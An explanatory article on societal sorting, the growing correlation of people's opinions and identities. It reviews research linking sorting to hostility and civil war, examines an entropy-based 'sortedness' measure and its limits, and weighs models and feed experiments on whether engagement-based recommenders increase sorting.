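# Societal sorting as a systemic risk of recommender systems

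## What is societal sorting, and why might it be harmful?

Societal sorting is an increase in how strongly people's attributes correlate across a population, including their opinions, identities and demographic traits such as religion, income and place of residence. In a strongly sorted society, knowing one of a person's attributes, such as their religion, is enough to guess many others, such as how they vote. Political scientists have studied sorting mostly in the United States, where they call it partisan sorting because other attributes have become more correlated with party affiliation.

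A recommender system, or recommender, is software that selects and ranks the items each user of a platform sees, such as social media posts, news articles, videos, songs, or products. Many recommenders learn from what a user clicked on or watched before, so two people who open the same app at the same moment can see quite different things.

*Societal Sorting as a Systemic Risk of Recommenders* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2024), presented at the RecSys conference, argues that recommenders may sort the societies that use them. Its abstract (RecSys, *Accepted Contributions*, 2024) describes a simple model in which ranking posts by each user's likely engagement creates a steady tendency towards sorting. Bridging-based ranking, which favours content approved of by people who usually disagree, weakens that tendency in the model. The paper then discusses what this means for the Digital Services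 Act, the EU regulation that obliges the largest platforms to assess and mitigate society-wide harms.

Sorting matters for regulation only if it does damage. "Societal sorting as a systemic risk of recommender systems" argues mainly that it does so by raising the risk of escalating conflict, because it reinforces us-and-them identities and leaves fewer affiliations that cut across them.

### Extremism, polarization and sorting

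A hypothetical town of 100 adults is considering whether to build a bypass road and whether to let shops open on Sundays. Each resident rates each proposal from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for).

Extremism is a property of a person. A resident who rates the bypass 10 holds an extreme view of it, whatever the neighbours think. Polarization, in the narrow sense, describes how opinions on one issue are spread across the town. If everyone rates the bypass between 4 and 6 in January, and by December half the town rates it 1 and the other half 9, opinion on the bypass has polarized. An observer can establish this without knowing what residents think about other issues, such as Sunday opening.

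Sorting is a property of how the answers combine. Suppose that each proposal has 50 supporters and 50 opponents in December, and the same numbers a year later, but that the combinations change:

| Bypass | Sunday opening | Residents in December | Residents a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | 25 | 50 |
| For | Against | 25 | 0 |
| Against | For | 25 | 0 |
| Against | Against | 25 | 50 |

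Fifty people changed their minds about Sunday opening during the year, 25 in each direction. A pollster looking at one question at a time will find no change. The joint distribution (how the combinations of attributes are spread) changed, but the marginal distributions (how each attribute is spread on its own) did not.

The town contains no more disagreement than before. Two residents picked at random still differ on about one of the two questions on average, but those who disagree on one now also disagree on the other. In December, a supporter of the bypass agreed about the shops with 25 of its 50 opponents. A year later, none of the opponents share the supporter's view of the shops. Such points of agreement are cross-cutting ties, meaning memberships or traits that people share with others who differ from them in some other respect. Sorting does not require extreme views. The town would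 have sorted just as completely if residents had rated everything 4 or 6 instead of 1 or 9.

Scholars disagree about the vocabulary. The 2024 abstract distinguishes polarization from sorting, but *Polarization as Probabilistic Dependence* (Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre, 2023) treats sorting as a kind of polarization and proposes a formula for its degree, while noting that both usages appear in the literature. In *Becoming an Ideologue* (2022), the sociologist Rawlings divides the polarization of attitudes into extremism and "alignment", which is close to sorting, and uses "social sorting" to mean the political segregation of people's friends and acquaintances. A headline that polarization is rising can therefore refer to several different trends. Rawlings reports that decades of research on the United States have found clear growth in alignment but no average increase in extremity of opinion.

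### Cross-cutting ties, from Madison to the American parties

The worry about sorting is much older than social media. In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), James Madison defended a large republic by arguing that a greater variety of interests makes it less likely that a majority will share a motive to oppress everyone else. His argument concerns the number of factions, but it works only if they don't coincide, because a hundred interests that all divide a country along the same line amount to only two factions.

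The early sociologist Georg Simmel, in Rawlings's account, saw overlapping group memberships as a web that hinders the spread of hostility, and Max Weber thought that intersecting divisions lead to many-sided conflicts and stalemates. Peter Blau wrote in 1964 that "without cross affiliations, conflicts tend to be cumulative", since each new quarrel reopens the same split. The December town shows why overlap might limit hostility. Its campaigners for Sunday opening include both supporters and opponents of the bypass, who meet one another and have a reason to stay on speaking terms.

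Voting researchers took up the idea in the 1940s and called it cross-pressures. They expected people whose groups pulled them towards different parties to be less partisan and less likely to vote. The findings were hard to replicate, and by the late 1970s most researchers had stopped studying the subject.

Changes in the American parties revived interest in sorting. Until the 1960s, both the Democrats and the Republicans included many liberals and many conservatives. Since then, liberals have gathered in the Democratic Party and conservatives in the Republican Party. Political scientists broadly agree that this happened but disagree about what it means. Morris Fiorina and Matthew Levendusky viewed the change largely as a reorganization, with modest effects on how citizens behave. A Hoover Institution essay similarly argues that the public at large has not polarized and that the political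 middle still exists, though neither party welcomes it. Alan Abramowitz and others saw sorting as a symptom of a deep division in the electorate. Lilliana Mason argued that sorting itself makes people more hostile, even when their opinions on policy don't change.

### Civil war

The gravest harm attributed to sorting is organized violence. Gubler and Selway (2012), in *Horizontal Inequality, Crosscutting Cleavages, and Civil War*, studied its onset with data from more than 100 countries. They argue that a rebel leader will find it harder to raise an army from an ethnic group if other divisions run through it, because potential fighters are less likely to identify with the nationalist cause, the leader has less social control over them, and communication within the group is poorer. Consistent with this, a 2023 review by Thorburn and colleagues reports that the more religion, class or region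 cuts across ethnicity, the less likely civil war is to begin.

This is a correlation between countries. States with crossed divisions may also differ in wealth, institutions or colonial history, and causation can run the other way, since past violence drives people into separate regions. The civil-war research also concerns ethnicity, religion and region, which change over generations, whereas a recommender would first affect opinions and perhaps political identities. The findings make it plausible that crossed divisions help keep the peace in general, but they are weak evidence about what happens when opinions line up with one another in a rich democracy.

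### Hostility between parties

Most of the research concerns a milder harm, affective polarization, the dislike and distrust between members of opposing political groups. In *I Disrespectfully Agree*, Mason (2015) started from the idea that people support a party much as fans support a team, more out of loyalty and feeling than because they have calculated their interests. Psychologists had found that people whose group identities cut across one another tend to be more tolerant of outsiders. Mason reasoned that a Democrat who identifies as liberal should therefore feel more hostile to Republicans than a Democrat who identifies as conservative, even if their policy views are equally moderate.

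She tested this using the American National Election Studies, a long-running series of voter surveys, for the years 1972 to 2004. She gave each respondent a sorting score from 0 to 1, which multiplies how closely their party and ideological labels match by the strength of each identity. A strong Democrat who is also a strong liberal scores 1. Her measures of hostility included the gap between a respondent's ratings of the two parties on a "feeling thermometer", rescaled from 0 to 1, and whether the respondent reported anger at the other party's presidential candidate.

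Among strong partisans, with the extremity of their policy views held at the average, the predicted thermometer gap was 0.35 for the least sorted and 0.55 for the most sorted. The predicted chance of anger rose from 32 to 55 percent. Mason then compared less and more sorted people matched on ideology, demographics and extremity of policy views. The mean gap was 0.10 for the less sorted and 0.26 for the more sorted, and the figures for anger were 0.08 and 0.31. When she matched people on party instead of ideology, the mean gaps were closer, at 0.23 and 0.27, and the difference in anger was no longer statistically significant. People matched on ideology can still differ in how strongly they support their party, so part of the larger difference found when matching on ideology may come from party loyalty rather than alignment.

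Mason also followed the same people from 1992 to 1996. Among 105 people who became more sorted and answered every relevant question in both years, the thermometer gap grew from 0.26 to 0.38 and anger from 0.39 to 0.74, while their policy views did not become significantly more extreme. Mason accepts that the change in candidates between the two elections explains part of the rise in anger, though these respondents became angrier than the average person did.

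Mason writes of effects, but all of these results are observational, and matching removes only the differences that a survey records. Someone who becomes more interested in politics may adopt consistent labels and come to resent the other side at the same time, or the resentment may come first. Rawlings's analysis of General Social Survey panels allows friendships and politics to influence each other. Its outcome is ideology rather than hostility, and it found that people with more politically uniform circles became more ideological. Among conservatives this happened mainly because their identities grew stronger, and among liberals mainly because their attitudes became more aligned.

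### A weaker link

Mason (2016), in *A Cross-Cutting Calm*, extended this argument about party and ideology to social sorting, the alignment of party with identities such as religion and class. Bergeron-Boutin's (2024) master's thesis at McGill University, *Measuring Social Sorting and Its Association With Affective Polarization*, tested this wider claim with the same series of election surveys, extended to 2020.

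The method measures how well a statistical model can predict a person's party from social traits such as race, education, income, religious attendance and union membership. If the model gives a respondent a 90 percent chance of being a Democrat and a 10 percent chance of being a Republican, the sorting score is the difference, 0.8. The model estimates the weight of each trait separately for each election year, so it can account for changes in which traits divide the parties. Weekly religious attendance, for example, predicted almost nothing about party in 1972 but a great deal in 2020. The method also avoids a problem in Mason's later work, which counts evangelical identity as Republican for everyone, even though 94 percent of Black born-again Christians in the 2016 survey were Democrats.

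On this measure, American society has sorted only a little. The average score rose from 0.26 in 1972 to 0.36 in 2020, which means the odds of correctly guessing the typical respondent's party rose from 63–37 to 68–32. Older divisions, such as the one between Catholics and mainline Protestants, faded while new ones grew. When the model also includes self-reported ideology, the score rises much more, from 0.35 to 0.75.

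The link with hostility follows the same pattern. Moving from the bottom to the top of the scale of social traits is associated with 10.5 more points of affective polarization on a 100-point scale. This difference falls to 5.0 points with controls and to 3.3 when strength of partisanship is also included. Most of the association comes from the very top of the scale, where most respondents are Black Democrats. When the scale also includes ideology, the difference is 28.6 points without controls. With controls, it is 17.5 in the thesis's text and 26.0 in its table, but the association is large either way.

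Average affective polarization in these surveys rose by about 27 points between 1980 and 2020. A rise of 0.10 in social sorting, multiplied by the uncontrolled figure of 10.5, would account for roughly one of those points. The same calculation with ideology included gives about 11 points. Both estimates assume that the association is causal, which Bergeron-Boutin does not claim. They could also be too low, because the analysis compares individuals within the same election year. If living in a sorted society makes everyone more hostile, including people who are not sorted themselves, the analysis would miss that effect. A theory of cross-cutting ties would predict this kind of population-wide harm.

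Two further doubts apply to this whole line of research. First, people may respond to the parties as they imagine them rather than as they are. If Democrats picture nearly all Republicans as rural evangelicals regardless of the facts, changes in actual sorting might make little difference to how they feel about Republicans. Second, *The Rise of Affective Polarization*, a preprint on whether demographics or attitudes drive the trend, criticizes past work for lacking comparable measures of the two over time and for sometimes conflating them.

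It is also unclear how much harm the hostility does. Bergeron-Boutin cites experiments by David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and Sean Westwood, who reduced people's dislike of the other party and found no consistent change in outcomes such as support for democratic norms. Unlike the surveys, these were true experiments, but a short intervention may not reproduce the effects of decades of animosity on a country.

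### The case for some sorting

Sorting has advantages. Bergeron-Boutin points out that voters can choose between parties more easily when each stands for a recognizable set of ideas, and that a party without such a "brand" risks breaking up into factions. Sorted citizens also take more part in politics. In Mason's surveys, moving from least to most sorted was associated with taking part in nearly one more of five political activities, such as attending a rally or donating money. This too is a correlation, and the extra activity could reflect civic engagement or team spirit.

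Complete independence between attributes would be a strange goal. Thorburn and colleagues concede in their 2023 paper that it would leave people with little in common with their own families and communities.

This defence of sorted parties, however, applies only to ideological sorting. Voters can have clear choices without churchgoers gathering in one party and city dwellers in the other, and Bergeron-Boutin calls strictly social sorting neither inevitable nor necessary. It is harder to treat sorting as a single harm because, in surveys, hostility is most strongly associated with ideological sorting, which has the best arguments in its favour, and least strongly with demographic sorting.

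## How can sorting be measured?

The sorting scores in Mason's and Bergeron-Boutin's work depend on party. Someone studying religion and region, or a country with many parties, needs a more general measure. *Polarization as Probabilistic Dependence*, the 2023 paper by Thorburn and colleagues, proposes one formula for any number of attributes, none of which has to be party.

### The problem with unanimity

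Thorburn and colleagues keep a running list of formal measures of polarization, which had 25 entries in 2023. Many of these reach their minimum only when everyone is the same. Suppose an observer measures polarization in the town by the average gap between two residents' ratings of the bypass. The score is zero only if all 100 residents give the same rating, so a platform that tried to minimize it would have a reason to push everyone towards a single opinion. The paper calls such measures "unsafe" to optimize.

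"Societal sorting as a systemic risk of recommender systems" proposes independence as the opposite of polarization. When attributes are independent, people can disagree about everything, but knowing one of a person's attributes doesn't help you guess another. The paper adds that this goal fits research on the wisdom of crowds, which often works best when voters judge independently.

However, independence does not rule out unanimity. If every resident gives the same two answers, the answers are trivially independent, because each is already certain without knowing the other. Under the proposal, a diverse population can count as unpolarized, but it does not count as less polarized than a unanimous one.

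### From entropy to sortedness

The formula uses entropy, the average uncertainty about an attribute. If p(x) is the share of people with value x, then

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible values. The unit is the bit. A question that splits the town 50–50 has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90–10 split has 0.47 bits, and unanimity has none. Joint entropy, H(X, Y), applies the same formula to combinations of attributes.

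Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one attribute reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y).

Total correlation extends this to any number of attributes. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and is zero exactly when the attributes are all independent. Despite its name, it detects any kind of dependence, not only linear relationships.

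Total correlation has no fixed maximum, so the authors divide it by an upper bound. The joint entropy can never be smaller than the largest separate entropy, because anyone who knows a person's full combination of attributes also knows the most uncertain one. This gives the measure they call sortedness:

S = (sum of H(Xᵢ) − joint H) / (sum of H(Xᵢ) − max H(Xᵢ)).

In the paper's example, people are either left or right and either rich or poor. If each attribute splits the population evenly, each has an entropy of 1 bit, so the denominator is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

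| Population | Left, rich | Left, poor | Right, rich | Right, poor | Joint entropy | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully aligned | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Partly aligned | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.72 bits | 0.28 |
| Independent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits | 0 |

S can be low even when alignment is quite noticeable, as in the middle row. In that population, an observer who knows someone's politics can guess their wealth correctly 80 percent of the time, yet S is only 0.28. If the guess were right 60 percent of the time, S would be 0.03.

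High scores can also be misleading. If 99 residents support both the bypass and Sunday opening and one resident opposes both, the two answers match perfectly and S is 1, the same as in a town where half the residents support both and half oppose both. Total correlation is 0.08 bits in the first town and 1 bit in the second. Dividing by the upper bound puts every population on the same scale, but it removes information about how much disagreement there is. If all residents give the same answers, S is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined.

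### More than two attributes

Earlier studies of cross-cutting divisions, including those on civil war, compared attributes two at a time or averaged such comparisons. Both methods can miss a pattern that appears only when three attributes are considered together.

Suppose the town splits evenly and independently on the bypass and Sunday opening, and the bowls club consists of exactly those residents whose two answers match. Club membership alone doesn't help predict a resident's view of the bypass, and the same is true of every other pair of attributes. But any two attributes determine the third. The separate entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy is 2 bits, so S = (3 − 2) / (3 − 1) = 0.5.

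Varley (2026), in *The many faces of multivariate information*, explains that mutual information can be extended beyond two variables in more than one way, each reflecting a different intuition about what dependence means. Thorburn and colleagues chose total correlation because they found it the easiest to interpret and compute. An alternative, dual total correlation, is the joint entropy minus the uncertainty that remains about each attribute once all the others are known. Total correlation minus dual total correlation is called O-information, which is positive when attributes mostly repeat one another and negative when the dependence lies mostly in combinations of attributes, as in the bowls club.

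The choice matters for sorting because two very different towns can have the same S. In the table below, each of the three attributes splits the town evenly, and the third column gives the chance that two residents picked at random differ on all three.

| Three yes/no attributes | S | Pairs with nothing in common | O-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Third depends on whether the first two match | 0.5 | 0% | −1 bit |
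| First two aligned, third independent | 0.5 | 25% | 0 |
| All aligned | 1 | 50% | 1 bit |

In the bowls-club town, any two residents who differ at all share exactly one attribute. If cross-cutting ties reduce conflict, this town should be calmer than the fully independent town, where one pair in eight has nothing in common. Yet its sortedness is higher. A real population is unlikely to show such a neat pattern, but S still measures dependence in general, while the theory of conflict concerns only the kind in which the same people are opponents on every question. A researcher interested in conflict would do well to also report the share of pairs with nothing in common.

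### Lowering sortedness without moving public opinion

Thorburn and colleagues prove in their main theorem that sortedness can fall to any lower value, including zero, while every marginal distribution stays the same. They describe such a measure as "orthogonal to public opinion". By contrast, a platform that tried to reduce ordinary polarization on the bypass would have to change how many people favour it, and campaigners could fairly accuse it of taking sides.

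When attributes have a finite list of values, S can take any value between its current value and zero without any change in the marginal distributions. Blending the actual population with an imaginary one that has the same marginal distributions but independent attributes leaves those distributions unchanged, whatever the proportions. As the imaginary population's share rises from 0 to 100%, S moves continuously from its current value to zero, so it takes every value in between.

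Suppose 40 of the town's residents favour both proposals, 40 oppose both, and 10 hold each of the mixed positions, so S is 0.28. Five of those who favour both then turn against Sunday opening, and five of those who oppose both start to favour it. The four groups now have 35, 15, 15 and 35 members, and S has fallen to 0.12, although each proposal still has 50 supporters.

The guarantee holds in only one direction, because the marginal distributions can keep S below 1. If half the town is on the right but only a fifth is rich, S is 0.33 even when every rich resident is on the right. That is barely above the 0.28 for the looser 80–20 pattern between evenly split attributes. Scores for minorities and for evenly split groups are therefore hard to compare, and the paper lists comparability between populations as an open question.

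The theorem is a limited defence against charges of manipulation. Ten people in the example changed their minds, and if a recommender caused that, it influenced them. The paper acknowledges that reducing polarization without influencing people as individuals may be a contradiction. Its claim is about collective opinion. It also argues against holding the marginal distributions fixed, since "forced stasis and manipulated change are likely unethical".

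They also conclude that polarization could fall without disadvantaging existing political groups. This is true of groups defined by a single issue, such as the supporters of the bypass, but not of groups defined by a combination of issues. For example, 40 residents used to agree fully with a party that campaigns for both the bypass and Sunday opening, and now 35 do. Many real parties are coalitions of this kind and would have reason to object.

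The theorem also shows only that a less sorted population with the same totals exists. It does not provide a ranking method that would produce such a population, and the paper leaves open how far this can be achieved in practice.

### Why the continuous version fails

The paper states a stronger, two-way version of the theorem for continuous attributes, such as position on a left-to-right scale, but this version does not hold when the mathematics is checked.

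Entropy for continuous variables replaces the sum with an integral over a density, and it can be negative, with no lower limit. The proof assumes that once one of two perfectly dependent variables is known, the other adds zero entropy, which is true of discrete variables but not of continuous ones. Perfect dependence between continuous variables puts the whole population on a curve, where there is no joint density, and the joint entropy falls without limit as the population approaches that curve. The definition of sortedness requires finite entropies, so it does not cover perfect dependence, the case the proof needs for S = 1. The blends in the proof fail for the same reason, since each places part of the population on the curve.

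S can also exceed its supposed upper bound of 1. Suppose two attributes each follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πe), or about 2.05 bits, and if their correlation is r, their mutual information is −½ log₂(1 − r²). S is the mutual information divided by the entropy of one attribute, so it passes 1 when r exceeds about 0.97 and reaches 1.38 when r is 0.99.

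Even at moderate correlations, S depends on the units. With r = 0.8, S is 0.36. Multiplying both attributes by ten doesn't change the relationship between them but lowers S to 0.14, and dividing both by ten makes it −0.58. If both attributes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their entropies are zero and S is undefined. The authors ask in their closing section whether a change of scale affects sortedness. For continuous attributes it does, although reversing the direction of a scale, which is their example, doesn't change S.

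The division causes the problem, because total correlation itself does not change with the units. For some distributions, including the normal, varying the dependence in other ways would still give S every value from 0 to 1. But the theorem is false as stated, because it covers all continuous distributions. This does not affect the discrete theorem or the worked examples above.

### What the 2024 paper measures

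The abstract of "Societal Sorting as a Systemic Risk of Recommenders", on the RecSys site, defines sorting as an increase in "probabilistic dependence between multiple dimensions of individual difference". The 2023 measure is based on the same idea. The abstract uses the word "sortedness" but gives no formula, names no dataset and reports no measurement from a real platform.

Sortedness, from the 2023 paper, describes a population at one moment, whereas the 2024 definition describes a change, so detecting sorting under the later definition takes at least two measurements. The two can disagree. If the town moved from the 99–1 split described above to the 50–50 one, an assessor who tracked only S would see no change and miss a large increase in dependence. The peacebuilding organization Build Up (2025) takes another approach and calculates a "polarization footprint" for social media platforms.

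### From formula to data

A measurement of sorting covers only the attributes someone chose to include. Thorburn and colleagues say that anyone studying "overall societal polarization" would have to justify their list as comprehensive enough. The choice of attributes can change the result a great deal. If views on the bypass and Sunday opening are independent, S is 0, but asking about the bypass again in different words raises S to 0.5 if everyone answers consistently. Adding an unrelated question to a perfectly aligned pair lowers S from 1 to 0.5. A platform assessing itself could get a reassuring score by adding irrelevant traits, so it matters who chooses the list and whether they choose it before seeing the data.

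S also depends on how attributes are coded. For data on group membership, the paper suggests treating each group as a separate yes/no attribute. This works for groups that overlap freely, such as clubs. But if everyone belongs to one of two equally large parties, "member of party A" and "member of party B" are perfect opposites, so S is 1 before any other trait is included. Recording party as a single attribute avoids this problem.

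Opinions on a scale need binning, or dividing the scale into a limited number of ranges. This avoids the failures of the continuous version but makes the score depend on the ranges. In the earlier example of two normally distributed attributes with a correlation of 0.8, S is about 0.27 if a researcher splits each attribute at its midpoint. With 1,024 equally filled ranges, each attribute has an entropy of 10 bits, but the two still share at most 0.74 bits of information, so S cannot exceed 0.074. Comparisons over time or between countries are meaningful only if the ranges stay the same.

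Small samples, by contrast, inflate the score. Twenty yes/no attributes have more than a million possible combinations. A survey of 1,000 people can contain at most 1,000 of them, so the joint entropy calculated from its raw frequencies is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If all 20 attributes are independent and evenly split, the true joint entropy is 20 bits and the true S is 0, but the survey would give an S of at least 0.53. One way to check for this error is to shuffle each column of answers separately among the respondents, which removes any real dependence, and then recalculate the score. With only two yes/no attributes, the same survey would have almost no such error. Pairwise comparisons are therefore much easier to estimate, but they miss patterns like the bowls club.

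The difficulty is greatest for social networks. The paper suggests representing a network as a table with a row for each person and a column for each person or group they might be linked to, and treating the rows as the sample. In a network of 1,000 people who each have ten links chosen at random, this method gives an S of about 0.88, even though the links have no structure.

Platforms would often have to infer traits such as political views from behaviour, and the 2023 paper leaves open how to estimate sortedness from inferred data. Errors can bias the result in either direction. Suppose politics and wealth are perfectly correlated, and software identifies everyone's wealth correctly but their politics only 80 percent of the time, with errors equally common on both sides. The data will then show the 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 pattern, and S will be 0.28 even though the society is fully sorted. If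 the software instead infers politics from wealth, the two will match by construction, and S will be 1 even in a society where they are independent. Accuracy also changes over time, so S can rise even if users' views stay the same. In the first case, improving the software from 80 to 90 percent accuracy would raise S from 0.28 to 0.53.

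## Do recommenders increase sorting?

A rise in sortedness on a platform would not by itself show that the recommender was responsible, because parties also realign, people move house, and users choose for themselves whom to follow. The evidence about recommenders comes from models, in which ranking can sort a population, and from experiments on real feeds, which have mostly measured hostility rather than sorting.

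### How engagement ranking can align opinions

According to its abstract on the RecSys site, the 2024 paper reviews the mechanisms that can change sortedness and then models how a social media recommender alters its users' preferences. The hypothetical town, which is separate from the paper's model, illustrates how ranking by engagement could sort people.

Suppose again that 40 residents favour both the bypass and Sunday opening, 40 oppose both, and 10 hold each mixed position. An app can tell from past clicks where each resident stands on the bypass, but not on Sunday opening. It shows all 50 bypass supporters a post in favour of Sunday opening, because 80 percent of them favour it and so that post is most likely to engage them. For the same reason, it shows all 50 bypass opponents a post against Sunday opening.

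Suppose also that one in ten people who see a post they disagree with are persuaded by it. One of the ten bypass supporters who opposed Sunday opening now favours it, and one bypass opponent who favoured Sunday opening now opposes it. The number of residents with mixed views falls from 20 to 18, while each proposal still has 50 supporters. After seven such rounds, fewer than ten residents have mixed views, and S has risen from 0.28 to about 0.54.

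The result depends on how the app chooses posts. The table shows the average outcome of one round.

| Posts about Sunday opening | Residents with mixed views afterwards |
|---|---|
| Each camp sees only the post most likely to engage it | 18 |
| Each camp sees a mix that matches its own opinions, 80–20 | 20 |
| Everyone sees an equal mix | 23 |

Sorting increases only in the first row, where the app turns an 80 percent majority into 100 percent of what people see. This happens because the app lacks data on each person's view of Sunday opening and treats people like others who resemble them in one respect. If it had that data, it could show people only posts they already agreed with, and in this example nobody would change their mind.

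The process starts only if the two opinions are already somewhat correlated. If they were independent, the app would have no basis for showing the camps different posts. But a chance imbalance of one or two residents would be enough to start the process.

The 2024 paper shows a tendency of this general kind, but only in a model. The model assumes that recommended posts change people's preferences, and it is a conjecture that they do so strongly enough to sort a real society.

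### Contact beyond the local circle

The political scientist Petter Törnberg proposed a different route to sorting, which needs no personalized ranking. In his simulation, described in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), people become more alike when they interact. It extends Robert Axelrod's well-known model of how culture spreads. According to another team's summary in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics* (2025), the simulated people meet at random, prefer partners who resemble them, and adopt some of their partners' attributes. Those partners may live nearby or far away.

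When people interact only locally, the result is what Törnberg calls a "stable plural patchwork of cross-cutting conflicts". When they also interact at a distance, their conflicts align with party.

This can happen when a second town is sorted the opposite way. In the first town, 40 residents favour both proposals, 40 oppose both, and 10 hold each mixed position. In the second, because of its local history, 40 favour only the bypass, 40 favour only Sunday opening, 10 favour both and 10 favour neither. Each town has an S of 0.28, but together they have 50 people in each of the four groups, so their combined S is 0. A bypass supporter in the first town who looks at both towns will find as many allies on Sunday opening among the bypass's opponents as among its supporters.

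Now suppose people in the two towns start talking to each other, and the second town adopts the first town's pattern. Each town still has an S of 0.28, but now the combined population does too. Sorting has increased nationally without increasing in either town, and a study of one town would have missed it.

In Törnberg's model, wider contact causes sorting, whereas it should reduce sorting if the cause were isolation in filter bubbles, the narrow selections of agreeable content that personalization supposedly creates. In the interview *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division* (Hendrix, 2022), Törnberg said that most research on platforms such as Twitter and Facebook had found considerable interaction across party lines. His own research suggested that these exchanges were more like conflict than debate. He acknowledged that echo chambers exist, giving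 the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront as an example.

The two accounts may be compatible. In the 2025 summary, long-distance contact speeds up polarization only once people's preference for similar partners passes a threshold. A recommender could create both conditions by bringing in posts from far away and choosing the ones that suit each user, though this is an inference from the model. A feed without personalized ranking would also carry posts from distant strangers, so removing the recommender might not stop Törnberg's mechanism.

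Dislike of opponents could add to the effect. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* (Nettasinghe, Percus and Lerman, 2025) models choices that need not be political, such as whether to wear a mask or which car to buy. In the model, a population can reach consensus, split along party lines, or split along lines unrelated to party. If people dislike the other side more than they like their own, the population always splits, but only a split along party lines is partisan sorting.

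Field experiments on exposure to opposing views have produced conflicting results. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022) cites one in which seeing opposing views on Twitter increased polarization, and another in which two months of news from opposing outlets on Facebook reduced hostility between parties. The trials differed in platform and type of content, so they do not show whether such exposure generally helps or harms.

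### Creators, friends and online communities

Content creators respond to recommenders too. A video maker whose viewers mostly support the bypass has a reason to make more videos that please them. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proves that in its model, where users and creators both adapt, the outcome is always polarization.

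*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) adds friendships between users to this kind of model. Its main simulation has 600 users and 50 creators, whose opinions on two topics start at random values between −1 and 1. At each step, a user's opinion moves towards a weighted mix of their friends' opinions, the content they have just seen and their own starting opinion. Creators move towards their audiences.

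An engagement-only recommender offered each user the five creators whose opinions were closest to theirs, and over time users gathered in distinct clusters around creators. A second recommender matched content to the average opinion of the user's social circle instead of the user's own. When the circle included people up to three links away, clustering fell sharply and users still saw content fairly close to their views. At six links, clustering was also low, but the content suited users much less well.

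The study repeated the comparison on a real Facebook network of 4,039 users, adding 120 simulated creators and assigning similar opinions to users in the same part of the network. Because the opinions were assigned, the test shows that the method can work on a realistic pattern of friendships, but not that it changes what real people think. The study also defines "satisfaction" only as the closeness of content to a user's opinion, so any move away from the closest content must lower it.

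The study measured clustering, not sorting. Its score is high when users are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the nearest other cluster. If 150 users gathered at each of the four corners of the opinion space, the score would be close to its maximum, but a user's opinion on one topic would not help predict their opinion on the other, so S would be 0. If 300 gathered at each of two opposite corners, the score would again be close to its maximum, but S would be 1. Clusters in less regular positions would usually create some dependence between the topics, but measuring it would require a separate calculation.

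Similar people can also end up together without any recommender. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (2025) describes a simulation of 100 people who start out randomly spread across 20 online communities. Each person holds one of two fixed opinions, has only a weak preference for like-minded company, and can move between communities. The communities can become much more uniform than their members want. Community membership then predicts opinion, which is sorting if membership counts as an attribute. A platform whose user groups become more uniform therefore cannot conclude from this alone that its ranking is the cause.

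### Experiments on real feeds

Around the 2020 US election, academic teams led by Andy Guess and Brendan Nyhan worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds, feeds without reshared posts, or feeds with less content from like-minded sources. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarization, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

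Later trials have had more mixed results. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move potentially polarizing posts lower in people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter. After ten days, participants' feelings towards the opposing party had warmed by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Switching had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions but no effect on affective polarization.

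Stray and colleagues, whose co-authors include Luke Thorburn, ran a longer trial during and after the 2024 US election. Their extension changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of desktop users for up to six months. The 9,386 participants in the analysis saw either the platforms' normal ranking or one of five alternatives:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that software rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
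- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.
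- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 credible news outlets with a range of political leanings.

Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations when results from the five rankers were pooled. The gap between participants' feelings towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, partly because participants became cooler towards their own side. The gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so this reduction is equivalent to about two and a half years of growth. General trust in other people also rose slightly, but empathy for the other side and support for partisan violence did not change significantly.

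The pooled result would be weak evidence on its own, because it only just met the usual standard of statistical significance and was one of ten main outcomes. But the estimates for all five rankers were in the same direction, and Piccardi's team had found an effect of similar size, though only on feelings towards the opposing party. The trial also made users' reported experiences on the platforms slightly worse. They spent less time on Facebook and Reddit but more on X.

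Together, these trials make it plausible that ranking slightly affects hostility. They are also relevant to the persuasion assumed in the 2024 model, because they show that some feed changes can shift political attitudes. But feelings about a party and opinions on policy may respond differently to these changes, and the trials do not show that ordinary engagement ranking has made people's opinions more aligned.

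### What these trials miss

Sorting can increase while average opinions stay the same, as in the hypothetical town, so a study that finds no effect on average opinions doesn't rule out a large change in sorting. Neither does a study that finds no effect on hostility, if hostility responds to sorting only slowly.

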